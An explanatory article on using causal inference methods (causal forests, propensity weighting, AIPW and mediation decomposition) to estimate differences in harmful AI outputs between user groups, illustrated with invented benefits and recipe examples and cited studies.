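# Using causal forests to find where an AI system's harms differ most between user groups

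## Harm gaps, confounding and effects that vary

A causal forest is a machine-learning method for estimating how an effect varies with circumstances. A medical researcher might use one to learn which patients benefit most from a drug. An auditor of an AI system could use one to find the situations in which the system gives harmful answers to one group of users more often than to another, among users who asked for much the same thing. Researchers have run causal forests on criminal risk scores and used related adjustment methods on chatbot conversations. But as of December 2026, no published study appears to have run a causal forest on chatbot conversations with the user's group as the variable under study.

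### Deployment logs and harm gaps

Such an audit uses data from a deployment log, the stored record of real uses of an AI system, with prompts, outputs and metadata. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) describes a public log, WildChat-4.8M, which covers conversations from April 2023 to July 2025. Each entry holds the full exchange, along with the model used, the time, the number of turns, the detected language, the results of automatic moderation, the user's country and state, and a scrambled form of the IP address. The listed fields do not include age, gender or ethnicity, so an auditor would need another source to compare groups on those lines. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their ChatGPT histories, 202,590 conversations in all, and to state their age and gender.

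Suppose someone has also marked each output in a log as harmful or not. A harmful output might be wrong advice that costs a person a payment they were owed. The harm gap is the difference in the rate of harmful outputs between two user groups whose conversations are otherwise comparable. It does not measure how badly the same output hurts the people who receive it, which is called differential impact.

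The main difficulty is finding users in each group who are otherwise comparable. Two groups rarely bring the same requests to a system, and some requests go wrong more often, whoever makes them.

### An example with two kinds of question

A hypothetical assistant that answers questions about welfare benefits and recipes can serve as an example. The benefits half has a real counterpart in GOV.UK Chat. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (UK Government Digital Service, 2026) reported that more than 10,000 people asked the trial assistant 26,000 questions, on subjects including tax, benefits and visas.

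In the example, two user groups of the same size have 10,000 conversations each. Questions about benefits make up 70% of group 1's conversations and 30% of group 0's.

| Kind of question | Group 1: harmful / all | Group 0: harmful / all | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 1,400 / 7,000 (20%) | 360 / 3,000 (12%) | 8 points |
| Recipes | 120 / 3,000 (4%) | 280 / 7,000 (4%) | 0 points |
| All | 1,520 / 10,000 (15.2%) | 640 / 10,000 (6.4%) | 8.8 points |

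The bottom row gives the raw gap, which is 15.2% − 6.4% = 8.8 percentage points. It is larger than the gap for either kind of question because group 1 asks more of the questions that the assistant handles badly for everyone. If the assistant had given both groups harmful answers to benefits questions at the same 12% rate, group 1's overall rate would have been 9.6% and the raw gap would still have been 3.2 points.

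To remove that distortion, the auditor calculates what each group's rate would be if both had the same mix of questions. Of all 20,000 conversations, half are about benefits and half about recipes. With that mix, group 1's rate would be half of 20% plus half of 4%, or 12%, and group 0's would be half of 12% plus half of 4%, or 8%. The adjusted gap is 4.0 points, less than half the raw gap.

Adjustment alone still gives the auditor a poor guide to action. The gap is 8 points in benefits advice and zero in recipes, but a developer told only "4 points" might look for a moderate fault across the whole product. The 4.0 also depends on the chosen mix of benefits advice and recipes. It would be 5.6 points with group 1's mix and 2.4 with group 0's, even though the gaps within benefits advice and recipes would still be 8 and 0.

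A raw gap can also hide a real difference in harm. If the harm rates in the table stay the same but benefits questions make up 25% of group 1's conversations and 50% of group 0's, both groups have an overall harm rate of 8%. The raw gap is then zero, even though members of group 1 who ask about benefits still get harmful answers 8 percentage points more often than members of group 0 who do.

### How much real groups differ in what they ask

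The 70–30 split is extreme, and the differences found among actual users are smaller. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that coursework made up 26% of women's conversations in India and 18% of men's. Women's share was also higher in Pakistan and Nigeria, but men's was higher in Brazil, at 23% against 12%. Of these four differences, only the Indian one remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and very few gender differences in any topic did. The participants did paid online piecework, so the figures describe that group rather than whole countries.

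A difference in the mix of requests distorts the raw gap more when the difference is larger and when the kinds of request differ more in risk. If coursework questions had a 12% harm rate and all other questions 4%, an 8-point difference between groups in the share of coursework questions would shift the raw gap by about 0.6 points (0.08 × 8). That shift is small relative to a raw gap of 8 points, but it could account for all of a half-point gap.

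The topic of the earlier conversation can also matter. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) took tens of thousands of conversations between recruited participants and language models, added the same set of questions about salaries, benefits, medicine, law and politics to the end of each, and compared the answers. The topic generally predicted the answer better than the participant's demographic group did. For instance, people who had been talking about a job search got lower salary suggestions, and younger participants talked about job searches more. The differences between groups were small. Where they were statistically significant, the recommended salaries of the two most distant groups differed by about $360 on average. When the researchers added topic to their statistical model, the influence of the demographic variables typically fell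 by about 14%, so most of it remained. The study measured differences in advice, not harm, but it suggests that the circumstances measured from a log should include what came earlier in the conversation.

### Potential outcomes and the conditional average effect

Statisticians define a fair comparison precisely using potential outcomes, which are the outcomes a unit would have under each value of the treatment. The treatment is the variable whose effect the analyst wants to estimate. Here the unit is a conversation, and the treatment W is 1 if the user belongs to group 1 and 0 if the user belongs to group 0. The outcome Y is 1 if the output is harmful and 0 if it is not. Every conversation has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the outcome if the request had come from a member of group 1, and Y(0) is the outcome if it had come from a member of group 0.

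Athey and Imbens (2015), in *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, define the effect for a single unit as Y(1) − Y(0), the difference between its outcomes with and without the treatment. Nobody can observe this difference, because the log contains only the outcome for the group the user belonged to. The analyst has to use averages over many conversations instead, and these are only as reliable as the comparison between groups. The definition is also harder to apply to ethnicity or age, because nobody can assign them the way a doctor assigns a drug. It is clearest when the treatment is a signal of the group that the system can detect, such as a name or a dialect, since one can at least imagine the same request arriving with a different signal.

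If requests were assigned to the two groups at random, they would be alike on average and the raw gap would be a fair estimate of the effect. But users choose their own requests, so a log contains confounders, which are variables that are related to the treatment and also affect the outcome, distorting the comparison between groups. In the example, the kind of question is a confounder because group 1 asks about benefits more often and benefits answers are more often harmful. Someone who wanted the total effect of belonging to group 1 would count the choice of question as part of that effect and would not adjust for it. An audit of the system holds the question fixed because its subject is how the system treats a given request.

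The remedy is to compare conversations that match on their measured characteristics, X. For an AI system these make up the context of a use, such as the task, language, product, model version and date. Matching on them is enough only under an assumption called unconfoundedness: once the measured variables are held fixed, no confounder remains. In symbols,

{Y(0), Y(1)} ⊥ W | X,

where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". Among conversations with the same X, in other words, knowing the user's group tells the analyst nothing about what either potential outcome would be. The observed harm rate among group 1's benefits questions can then stand in for the rate that all benefits questions would have had if they had come from group 1:

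E[Y(1) | X = x] = E[Y(1) | W = 1, X = x] = E[Y | W = 1, X = x].

The first step uses unconfoundedness, and the second uses the fact that group 1's observed outcomes are its Y(1). The same argument works for group 0. Intuitively, an analyst who accepts unconfoundedness can treat observations with similar characteristics as if they came from a randomised experiment, as Wager and Athey (2017) explain in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*.

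That is a strong assumption. Suppose some benefits questions concern hard cases, such as disputed disability claims, and the assistant gives harmful answers to 28% of hard cases and 8% of simple ones, no matter who asks. Suppose also that hard cases make up 60% of group 1's benefits questions and 20% of group 0's. Group 1's harm rate on benefits questions would be 0.6 × 28% + 0.4 × 8% = 20%, and group 0's would be 0.2 × 28% + 0.8 × 8% = 12%. These are the rates in the table, even though the assistant treats the two groups identically. An auditor could adjust for difficulty and find no gap if the log recorded it, but would otherwise report a gap of 8 percentage points. The auditor could not detect this mistake from the data, because the assumption concerns outcomes that no log contains.

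The quantity that the rest of the method tries to estimate is the conditional average treatment effect, or CATE, the average effect among units with the same measured characteristics:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x].

Here τ(x) is the harm gap in one context. If unconfoundedness holds in the example, τ(benefits) is 0.08 and τ(recipes) is 0. The adjusted gap of 0.04 is the average of τ(x) over all conversations. An auditor can calculate these values by hand for two kinds of question, but needs a model when there are many variables. A common tool for the adjustment is the propensity score, the probability that a unit has the treatment given its measured characteristics.

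### Finding the contexts where the gap is large

Gaps in real AI systems do seem to vary a good deal. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models by having them assign one of five police priority levels to transcripts of invented emergency calls. Each transcript came in two versions that differed in a single demographic detail, such as whether the caller described the suspect as a Black man or did not mention race. The priorities for the two versions diverged when the seriousness of the incident was ambiguous and largely agreed when it was clear. The gender gap was much larger in Mandarin Chinese than in English, while the race gap was larger in English. Each demographic category had only five scenarios, so the contrast between ambiguous and clear incidents rests on few cases. Still, because the researchers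 wrote both versions of each transcript, differences in what people ask cannot explain the result.

An audit of the social media platform X found similar evidence. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts with AI agents acting out 14 fixed personas, and varied the age, gender or location that the platform could see. Averaged over all the personas, these changes mostly had no detectable effect on the content shown. For individual personas, the effects differed in size and even in direction, and statistical tests rejected the hypothesis that they were all the same. There were roughly twice as many significant effects for single personas as chance alone would produce. This is good evidence that the effects vary, but perhaps half of the significant findings for single personas are noise, which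 a search over contexts has to take into account.

The simplest search is a table of subgroups like the one above with more rows, but it soon becomes unmanageable. Ten topics, five languages, four products, six model versions and twelve months make 14,400 combinations, so a log of 26,000 questions would have fewer than two per combination on average. The analyst could merge rows until each has enough questions, but would have to guess which distinctions matter. An analyst who merges rows after looking at the results may end up searching for subgroups with extreme effects and reporting only those, a danger Wager and Athey describe. In clinical trials, researchers deal with this by naming their subgroups in advance, which makes strong but unexpected variation hard to discover.

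A causal forest uses the data to find the combinations of characteristics across which the gap changes most, including ones nobody specified in advance, and still gives confidence intervals that are valid in large samples. Athey and Imbens developed the type of decision tree it builds on, which splits the data by differences in effect and estimates those effects on separate data. Wager and Athey averaged many such trees into a forest.

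The nearest precedent for an audit of harm gaps comes from lending. *Practical Guide for Causal Pathways and Sub-group Disparity Analysis* (Kohankhaki, Raza and colleagues, 2024) used a causal forest with race as the treatment on census income data and on 466,566 home loan records from Washington State. Loan approval rates for Asian and non-Asian applicants differed by only 0.5 percentage points. The paper estimated a direct effect of 3 points in favour of non-Asian applicants, which was almost cancelled by differences in the opposite direction that ran through other variables. Overall rates hid a gap in the same way in the invented case where both groups had a harm rate of 8%. The analysis adjusted for the type of property and loan, whether the owner would live there, and the applicant's sex, income and loan amount, but not for credit history, which lenders weigh heavily. If credit histories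 differ between the groups, leaving them out could account for some or all of the 3 points, just as an omitted variable did in the example of the hard benefits cases.

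## What is compared: user groups, signals and measures of harm

The home loan study used the applicant's race as the treatment and the lender's decision as the outcome. An auditor of an AI system can ask in the same way how the user's group affects the system's output, but could also ask how that output affects the people who receive it. The two questions need different data and lead to different fixes.

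### The harm gap and differential impact

An estimand is the quantity a study is designed to estimate. For the harm gap, the estimand is the conditional average treatment effect (CATE), τ(x), with the user's group as the treatment.

For differential impact, the treatment is a property of the output. Let A be 1 if an answer about benefits is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let L be 1 if the user later loses a payment. L(1) and L(0) are then the user's potential outcomes with a wrong and a right answer. The estimand is the difference between the groups in the effect of a wrong answer:

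δ(x) = E[L(1) − L(0) | W = 1, X = x] − E[L(1) − L(0) | W = 0, X = x].

Group membership is used here only to sort users, so the analysis doesn't require imagining a change in it. Kowal (2024), in *Regression with race-modifiers*, estimated effects of this kind outside AI. Using records of 27,638 North Carolina pupils, he found that the effects of air pollution and residential segregation on reading scores varied by race. Unconfoundedness must still hold, but for A instead of W. Within a group, users with the same X who got wrong answers must have been as likely to lose a payment as those who got right ones, had they all received the same answers. Disputed claims would violate that assumption if they got more wrong answers and were also more likely to fail whatever the assistant said.

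Suppose the harmful answers in the earlier benefits example are all wrong answers, which make up 20% of the answers group 1 receives and 12% of those group 0 receives. Suppose a wrong answer raises the chance of losing a payment by 25 percentage points in group 1, whose members have nobody else to ask, and by 10 points in group 0, whose members often check with an adviser. The harm gap is then 8 points and the differential impact is 15 points. Per 100 questions, group 1 loses 5 payments because of wrong answers (0.20 × 25) and group 0 loses 1.2 (0.12 × 10). Cutting group 1's error rate to 12% would reduce its losses to 3 payments per 100 questions. Giving its members the same access to advisers as group 0 would reduce them to 2, even if the assistant stayed as it was.

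A developer can therefore use the harm gap to decide where to improve the system's answers, and differential impact to decide which errors call for warnings, human help or compensation. Differential impact can be large even where the harm gap is zero. Rehill and Biddle (2023), in *Fairness Implications of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation with Machine Learning Methods*, point out that causal forests usually inform a person who then weighs what is fair. They argue that such a model should give that person an accurate picture, and that the usual techniques for equalising a model's outputs across groups could make the picture less accurate.

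### Whether a group can be a treatment

Estimating a harm gap means treating group membership as a cause, which many statisticians reject. In 1986 Paul Holland argued that an attribute cannot be a cause in an experiment, because a unit could change the attribute only by ceasing to be the same unit. The economist James Heckman replied that Holland had confused a practical problem with a theoretical one, since an effect can be well defined even if it can't be estimated from any data. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, quotes Holland's argument and describes a related problem of timing, which is that race shapes a person's schooling, income and speech from birth, so most of what an analyst might hold fixed is partly a result of race.

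Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, proposed avoiding both problems by studying perceptions of a trait instead of the trait itself. The unit becomes the decision-maker. Greiner explains in *Timing Is Everything* that the treatment begins when the decision-maker first perceives the trait. The analyst can hold fixed whatever was determined before then.

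This suits an AI system well because the unit becomes one request to one version of the system, and an auditor can send the same request with different names or in different dialects.

But names often do not evoke one stable idea of the group, although the approach assumes that they do. *A Constructivist Perspective on Empirical Discrimination Research* (Rose, 2022) recounts a study of how Americans interpret first names. Birth records list roughly 80% of children named Bria as Black, and the same share of children named Tamika. Yet fewer than 30% of survey respondents associated Bria with being Black, compared with close to 90% for Tamika. Brias' mothers were also nearly four times as likely as Tamikas' mothers to have some college education. An audit that used "Tamika" to signal race might therefore also vary perceived class, while using "Bria" might barely vary perceived race. A language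 model could associate the names differently from the respondents, which is another reason to test several names and report the results for each separately.

Kohler-Hausmann's own objection would apply even if names signaled race perfectly. She views race as a social category built by history and institutions. On this view, a name or a skin tone matters because of the meanings attached to it, so an analyst who separates the signal from those meanings has not isolated race. She compares the attempt to stripping a country of its history, language and institutions to measure the effect of being Germany rather than Uruguay.

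Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, apply the argument to a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. This gap arose because women applied more often to competitive departments, and it vanished within departments. A common analysis treats the choice of department as one route from sex to admission and calls whatever remains the direct effect of sex. This assumes modularity, meaning that an analyst can alter one causal link and leave the others as they were. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject this assumption because, in their view, the fact that more men than women apply to study mathematics is part of what sex means as a social category, so changing that pattern would change the category too.

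Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) address the perception approach in a later paper, *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*. They cite studies in which names associated with Black Americans also triggered beliefs about income and criminal record. An analyst who holds those beliefs fixed may be removing part of what people perceive when they perceive race, while one who lets them vary needs a reason for calling the whole difference discrimination. They conclude that researchers must say what the perception includes and which differences in treatment are unjust, but not that tests of discrimination are impossible.

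In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race*, Weinberger (2021) accepts that sociology and ethics help settle what counts as a signal of race, but argues that causal tests can still detect discrimination once that is settled.

This dispute affects how an audit should word its findings more than how it calculates them. If changing a name from Emily to Tamika raises the rate of harmful answers, then the name caused the increase, whatever race is. Calling the increase racial discrimination requires an argument about what the name conveys and why the difference is wrong, and the critics are right that statistics cannot supply it. Their objection is stronger against a claim such as "being Black raises the harm rate by 8 points", which has no clear meaning until someone specifies what would change and what would stay the same.

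An auditor who wants to avoid the dispute can report an adjusted disparity, the difference between the groups' observed harm rates among conversations with the same measured characteristics:

E[Y | W = 1, X = x] − E[Y | W = 0, X = x].

The calculation is the same as for the harm gap, but the auditor no longer claims that group membership caused the difference. Kohler-Hausmann cites a similar reading by the epidemiologists Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson. They interpret the racial difference in health that is left after adjusting for socioeconomic status as the inequality that would remain if Black people had the same distribution of that status as white people. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object in their 2020 paper that such an imagined world may reveal little about whether a practice is fair in the actual one.

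The adjusted disparity is still useful for some decisions. In the earlier example of disputed disability claims, the gap of 8 points is correct as an adjusted disparity, because members of group 1 do get harmful answers to benefits questions more often. It is not evidence that the assistant responds to the user's group, since the assistant treated both groups identically. A developer could use the gap as a reason to improve answers about disputed claims, which would help group 1 most, but it would not help a regulator who needs to know whether the assistant treats the same request differently for different groups.

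### Which variables to hold fixed

A language model computes its output from its input, usually with some random sampling. The input may include the prompt, the earlier conversation, a stored profile and the developer's instructions. The user's group can affect the output only through this input. If X recorded the whole input, matched conversations with the same model would have the same chance of every output, so matching would remove any gap in the outputs themselves. The auditor therefore has to decide which parts of the input are the request and which parts signal the user's group.

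The date is usually safe to hold fixed. If group 1 started using the assistant after an upgrade, its harm rate would be lower for a reason unrelated to how the system responds to its members. The task is also a confounder, as in the benefits and recipes example.

Writing style and prompt length are harder because they may be mediators, variables through which the treatment affects the outcome. Suppose members of group 1 get worse answers because they write in a dialect that the assistant often misreads. An auditor who compared only prompts in the same dialect would remove the part of the gap that the dialect causes. But if the treatment is a name in the user's profile, the dialect of the prompt is a confounder, and the auditor should hold it fixed. In health research, *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* similarly notes that socioeconomic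 position may be a confounder when researchers measure it at birth and a mediator when they measure it in adulthood.

Courts have disagreed with statisticians about such choices. Kohler-Hausmann describes a case about policing in Alamance County, North Carolina, in which the government's expert used 20,059 traffic stop forms to estimate how being Latino affected what happened after a stop. The judge found the analysis inadequate, partly because it did not account for things like how drivers reacted to the police. Under Greiner and Rubin's approach, these are dangerous to control for, because the officer had already perceived the driver's ethnicity, which may have influenced both the encounter and the record of it. Similarly, an audit of a chatbot's first answer should not adjust for the user's second message or the total number of turns, because both come after that answer.

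Adjusting for education can also weaken the signal. Rose examined US survey data in which controls for education, location and test scores greatly reduced the wage gap between Black and white workers. These controls also reduced the differences in how the workers sounded, so the remaining comparison was partly between people whom employers might perceive as more alike. He calculates that if speech determines perceived race, the reduction in the wage gap would be 40% smaller. Similarly, an auditor who matches chatbot users on detailed vocabulary may end up comparing group 0 with the members of group 1 who write most like group 0.

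### Total, direct and spurious differences

Research on causal fairness turns these choices into definitions. A decision is counterfactually fair if its distribution would be the same had the person belonged to another group. Yang, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2020), in *Causal intersectionality for fair ranking*, show that the result depends on how the analyst treats mediators, the variables through which group membership affects the decision. They call a mediator "resolving" if it is a legitimate basis for decisions even when it leads to disparities. In their invented example, a moving company scores job applicants partly on weight-lifting ability, which is lower on average among women. If ability is resolving, the analyst changes the applicant's sex in the model and keeps the observed ability. If it is not, the analyst also changes ability to what the model predicts for the other sex. Yang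 and colleagues also apply this to combinations of groups, because a ranking can look fair for women and for Black people separately and still be unfair to Black women.

Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026), in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, use a decomposition that splits a raw gap into three parts. Let M stand for the mediators and let Y(1, M(0)) be the outcome if the user belonged to group 1 but the mediators had the values they would have in group 0. Then the raw gap is the sum of

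- direct: E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0) | W = 0],
- indirect: E[Y(1) − Y(1, M(0)) | W = 0],
- spurious: E[Y(1) | W = 1] − E[Y(1) | W = 0].

(Okanović and colleagues define the indirect and spurious effects in the reverse direction and subtract them, which gives the same total.) The spurious part comes from background variables, Z, that are associated with the group but are not results of it. The only unfamiliar term is the mixed outcome Y(1, M(0)). Plečko (2026), in *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gives a general formula that lets an analyst calculate its average from observed data:

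E[Y(1, M(0)) | W = 0] = Σ E[Y | W = 1, z, m] P(m | W = 0, z) P(z | W = 0),

where the sum runs over all values of z and m. In words, the analyst takes group 1's harm rates and applies them to group 0's mix of tasks and mediators.

In the benefits and recipes example, let Z be the kind of question and M the length of the prompt, and suppose the benefits questions divide as follows.

| Benefits questions | Group 1: share | Group 1: harmful | Group 0: share | Group 0: harmful |
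|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 90% | 21% | 40% | 18% |
| Long prompts | 10% | 11% | 60% | 8% |
| All | 100% | 20% | 100% | 12% |

Recipe answers are harmful 4% of the time at any length. 15% of benefits answers would be harmful with group 1's harm rates and group 0's prompt lengths (0.4 × 21% + 0.6 × 11%). Benefits questions make up 30% of group 0's questions, so the mixed outcome averages 0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 4% = 7.3%. Group 0's actual rate is 6.4%, so the direct part is 0.9 points. Switching to group 1's prompt lengths as well would raise the rate to 8.8%, so the indirect part is 1.5 points. The remaining 6.4 points of the 8.8-point raw gap are spurious and come from the different mix of questions.

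Someone who thinks group membership affects which question a user asks would count those 6.4 points as indirect rather than spurious, so the label "spurious" depends on the causal diagram and not on the data.

The same decision changes what a causal forest would estimate. Among benefits questions, the gap is 8 points if the auditor leaves prompt length out of X and 3 points at either length if the auditor includes it. An auditor could reasonably report both the total difference of 8 points for people who ask about benefits and the 3 points that prompt length does not explain. Calling the 3-point difference "direct" means only that it does not pass through the measured mediators. Group membership must still affect the model through something else in the input, such as a name or a dialect.

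Whether the other 5 points are acceptable depends on what Okanović and colleagues call business necessity, a term borrowed from law. In their example, an analyst has a language model write profiles of job applicants and removes the direct effect of sex on salary, but allows an effect that passes through education. A developer might similarly defend the 5 points by arguing that short questions leave out facts the assistant needs, though users could reply that the assistant should ask for them.

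Okanović and colleagues tested their method by removing all three effects from stories that four language models wrote about invented people. In all 20 comparisons, the remaining disparity was statistically indistinguishable from zero. However, they used population surveys and an artificial population rather than deployment logs. Splitting a gap into direct and indirect parts also requires that no unmeasured variable affects both the mediator and the outcome. In a benefits log, whether a claim is disputed could be such a variable, since disputed claims may lead to both longer prompts and more harmful answers. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection applies too, because the calculation changes the group but leaves the mediators as they were. The objection is weaker for prompt length, which an auditor can change without altering what the group is, than for a dialect that is part of the group's identity.

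### Choosing the harm

The result also depends on which harm Y records. Factual error seems the simplest choice, particularly for benefits advice, where the auditor can check an answer against published rules. But an answer can be right in general and wrong for the person who asked. If the assistant leaves out a rule's exception for carers, identical answers would mislead more people in a group with more carers. The auditor would need to know users' circumstances to find this difference in harm.

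Refusals are easier to spot because they are visible in the output. But they are harmful only when the system should have answered, so the auditor has to judge the request as well. Counting errors without refusals can also mislead, as in this separate invented case.

| Per 100 benefits questions | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Refused without good reason | 20 | 5 |
| Answered wrongly | 10 | 12 |
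| Answered correctly | 70 | 83 |

Group 1 gets 13 fewer correct answers per 100 questions than group 2, even though it also gets fewer wrong answers and the error rates among answered questions are almost equal (10 of 80 and 12 of 95). An auditor should therefore keep refused requests in the data. Refusals and errors should be reported separately because a person who gets no answer may look elsewhere, while one who gets a wrong answer may act on it.

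Stereotyping is harder to record conversation by conversation. Plečko studied it by asking ten open-weight models for stories about people of a given race, sex and age, and comparing the characters with US survey data. Among survey respondents of the same age, sex, education and income, Black and Hispanic people were 3.8 percentage points less likely than white people to use marijuana every month. When Google's Gemma 3 27B supplied the characters' education, income and marijuana use, Black and Hispanic characters were 4.3 points more likely than comparable white characters to do so. This reversal can be seen only by comparing many stories. The study also compared groups of characters, whereas a harm gap compares groups of users. A log audit would need a definition of stereotyping that applies to a single output, such as an unprompted assumption about the user's job or habits. It could also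 use a number as the outcome, as Neplenbroek and colleagues did with recommended salaries.

Later injury, such as a lost payment or a delayed visit to a doctor, is closest to what people care about. A deployment log rarely contains it, because it happens after the conversation ends. To measure it, the auditor would have to follow up with users or link the log to other records, and some users would be impossible to trace. A gap in later injury also mixes how often each group receives bad outputs with how much those outputs harm them. In the example of lost payments, group 1 lost 3.8 more payments per 100 questions than group 0. The developer could not decide from that figure alone whether to correct the answers or pay for advisers. An auditor who can measure later injury should therefore record the outputs as well, and estimate the harm gap and the differential impact separately. An auditor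 with only a log can estimate the harm gap in errors or refusals, if someone scores the outputs equally well for both groups.

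## Adjusting for differences in use with propensity scores

After the outputs in a log are scored, the auditor still has to compare groups that ask for different things. In the benefits and recipes example, giving both groups the same mix of questions lowered the raw gap from 8.8 points to 4.0. That calculation needs a harm rate for each group in every context, and a real log has too many contexts to estimate them all. The propensity score, e(x) = P(W = 1 | X = x), reduces a conversation's measured characteristics to one number, the probability that a conversation with those characteristics came from group 1.

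Group 1 asked 7,000 of the 10,000 benefits questions and 3,000 of the 10,000 recipe questions, so the propensity scores are 0.7 and 0.3. When X contains more variables, the auditor estimates the score with a model, such as a logistic regression, that predicts the group from X.

### Matching

Matching means pairing conversations from one group with similar conversations from the other. Exact matches soon become hard to find, but Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin showed in 1983 that paired conversations need only have the same propensity score. Two conversations with the same score may still differ, but among all conversations with that score, the measured characteristics have the same distribution in both groups.

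In the example, the auditor can form 3,000 pairs of benefits questions and 3,000 pairs of recipe questions. The gap is 8 points for benefits questions and zero for recipe questions, so the average gap is 4.0 points. This wastes data, because 4,000 benefits questions from group 1 and 4,000 recipe questions from group 0 have no partner. If the auditor instead used some group 0 conversations more than once, every group 1 conversation could have a partner, and the average gap would be 5.6 points, the gap for group 1's mix of questions.

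### Inverse-propensity weighting

Inverse-propensity weighting (IPW) keeps every conversation and gives more weight to the kinds that are scarce in their group. Each conversation's weight is 1 divided by the probability of the group it actually came from:

gap = (1/n) Σ [ W·Y / e(X) − (1 − W)·Y / (1 − e(X)) ].

| Conversations | Number | Weight | Weighted number | Weighted harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
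| Group 1, benefits | 7,000 | 1/0.7 = 1.43 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Group 1, recipes | 3,000 | 1/0.3 = 3.33 | 10,000 | 400 |
| Group 0, benefits | 3,000 | 1/0.3 = 3.33 | 10,000 | 1,200 |
| Group 0, recipes | 7,000 | 1/0.7 = 1.43 | 10,000 | 400 |

After weighting, both groups have the same mix of questions. Group 1's harm rate is 2,400 / 20,000 = 12% and group 0's is 1,600 / 20,000 = 8%, so the gap is 4.0 percentage points.

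Other weights give the gap for other populations. Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky (2016), in *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting*, give a general rule in which a function h(x) sets how much each kind of conversation counts. The weights are h(x)/e(x) for group 1 and h(x)/(1 − e(x)) for group 0. Setting h(x) to 1 gives IPW. Setting it to e(x) gives the gap for group 1's mix of conversations, and setting it to 1 − e(x) gives the gap for group 0's. Li and colleagues also use these weights to compare racial groups. They treat the result as a descriptive comparison of a trait nobody can assign, much like the adjusted disparity.

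### Adding a model of harm

IPW is only as good as the propensity model. An auditor could instead model the harm rates directly, with μ₁(x) and μ₀(x) as the predicted rates for the two groups, and average the difference. Augmented inverse-propensity weighting (AIPW), which researchers have already applied to refusals in chat logs, does both. It starts from the predicted difference and uses the weights to correct the predictions wherever they miss:

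gap = (1/n) Σ [ μ₁(X) − μ₀(X) + W·(Y − μ₁(X)) / e(X) − (1 − W)·(Y − μ₀(X)) / (1 − e(X)) ].

Suppose a bad harm model ignores the kind of question and predicts 15.2% for every group 1 question and 6.4% for every group 0 question. The predicted difference is the raw 8.8 points. For group 1, the predictions are too low for benefits questions and too high for recipe questions, and the weights count the recipe errors more heavily because group 1 asks few recipe questions. Correcting for the weighted errors lowers group 1's rate by 3.2 points, to 12%. The same correction raises group 0's rate by 1.6 points, to 8%, so the gap is again 4.0 points.

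If the harm model is right but the propensity model wrongly gives every conversation a score of 0.5, IPW alone returns 8.8 points. AIPW still returns 4.0, because the harm model's errors average zero within each kind of question and still do after the wrong weights are applied. If both models are wrong in these ways, AIPW also returns 8.8.

With estimates ê and μ̂₁ in place of the true e and μ₁, the error in group 1's rate is

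E[ (e(X) − ê(X)) · (μ₁(X) − μ̂₁(X)) / ê(X) ].

The bias in the adjusted estimate is zero if either the propensity model or the harm-rate model is exactly right. If both are slightly wrong, the bias is roughly the product of their errors, so a 10% error in the propensity score and a 2-point error in the harm rate shift the estimate by only about 0.2 points.

### Cross-fitting

Flexible machine-learning models bring another problem, which is that they partly memorise the data they learn from. If the harm model has memorised a harmful answer, it predicts nearly 1 for that conversation. The term Y − μ₁(X) is then close to zero, and the weights have no error left to correct, however badly the model would predict a similar conversation it had never seen. Cross-fitting prevents this by making every prediction with models that did not learn from the conversation in question:

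1. Divide the users at random into, say, five folds.
2. Set one fold aside and fit the propensity and harm models on the other four.
3. Use those models to predict e, μ₁ and μ₀ for the conversations in the fold set aside.
4. Do the same for every fold, then average the AIPW formula over all conversations.

The auditor should split the data by user because conversations from the same person tend to be similar. Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues set out the general approach in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (2016). The approach combines cross-fitting with formulas that tolerate small model errors.

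Both AIPW and cross-fitting matter in practice. Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, ran simulations modelled on data about 9,915 people, some of them eligible for a workplace pension plan. The true average effect of eligibility on household financial assets was about $6,889. The average of the AIPW estimates was $47 away from the true value with cross-fitting and $142 away without it, while the average of the IPW estimates was about $750 away in both cases. Individual estimates were further off, because high and low errors cancel in an average. The typical error was about $500 for AIPW and $920 for IPW, and cross-fitting barely changed it. The 95% confidence intervals for AIPW contained the true value 94.5% of the time with cross-fitting and 91.1% without. *Machine learning for causal inference* (2020) also found that cross-fitting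 improved such estimators, using a slower version that fits the two models on separate parts of the data. Unconfoundedness held by design in the pension simulations, but an auditor cannot count on it in a real log.

### Turning prompts into covariates

Task, language and date are easy to adjust for, but much of what makes a request risky is in its wording. An auditor can adjust for wording with an embedding, a list of numbers computed from a text so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. Freyaldenhoven (2026), in *When Can We Work in Embedding Space*, analysed a simple model in which every document is a mixture of topics. In that model, controlling for the embedding amounts to controlling for the mixture of topics, so it removes confounding only if the topics capture it. They might not capture the difference between disputed and routine disability claims, which might involve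 much the same topics. The proof covers only averages of word vectors. Embeddings from newer language models may capture more, but an auditor shouldn't assume that they reflect whether a claim is disputed.

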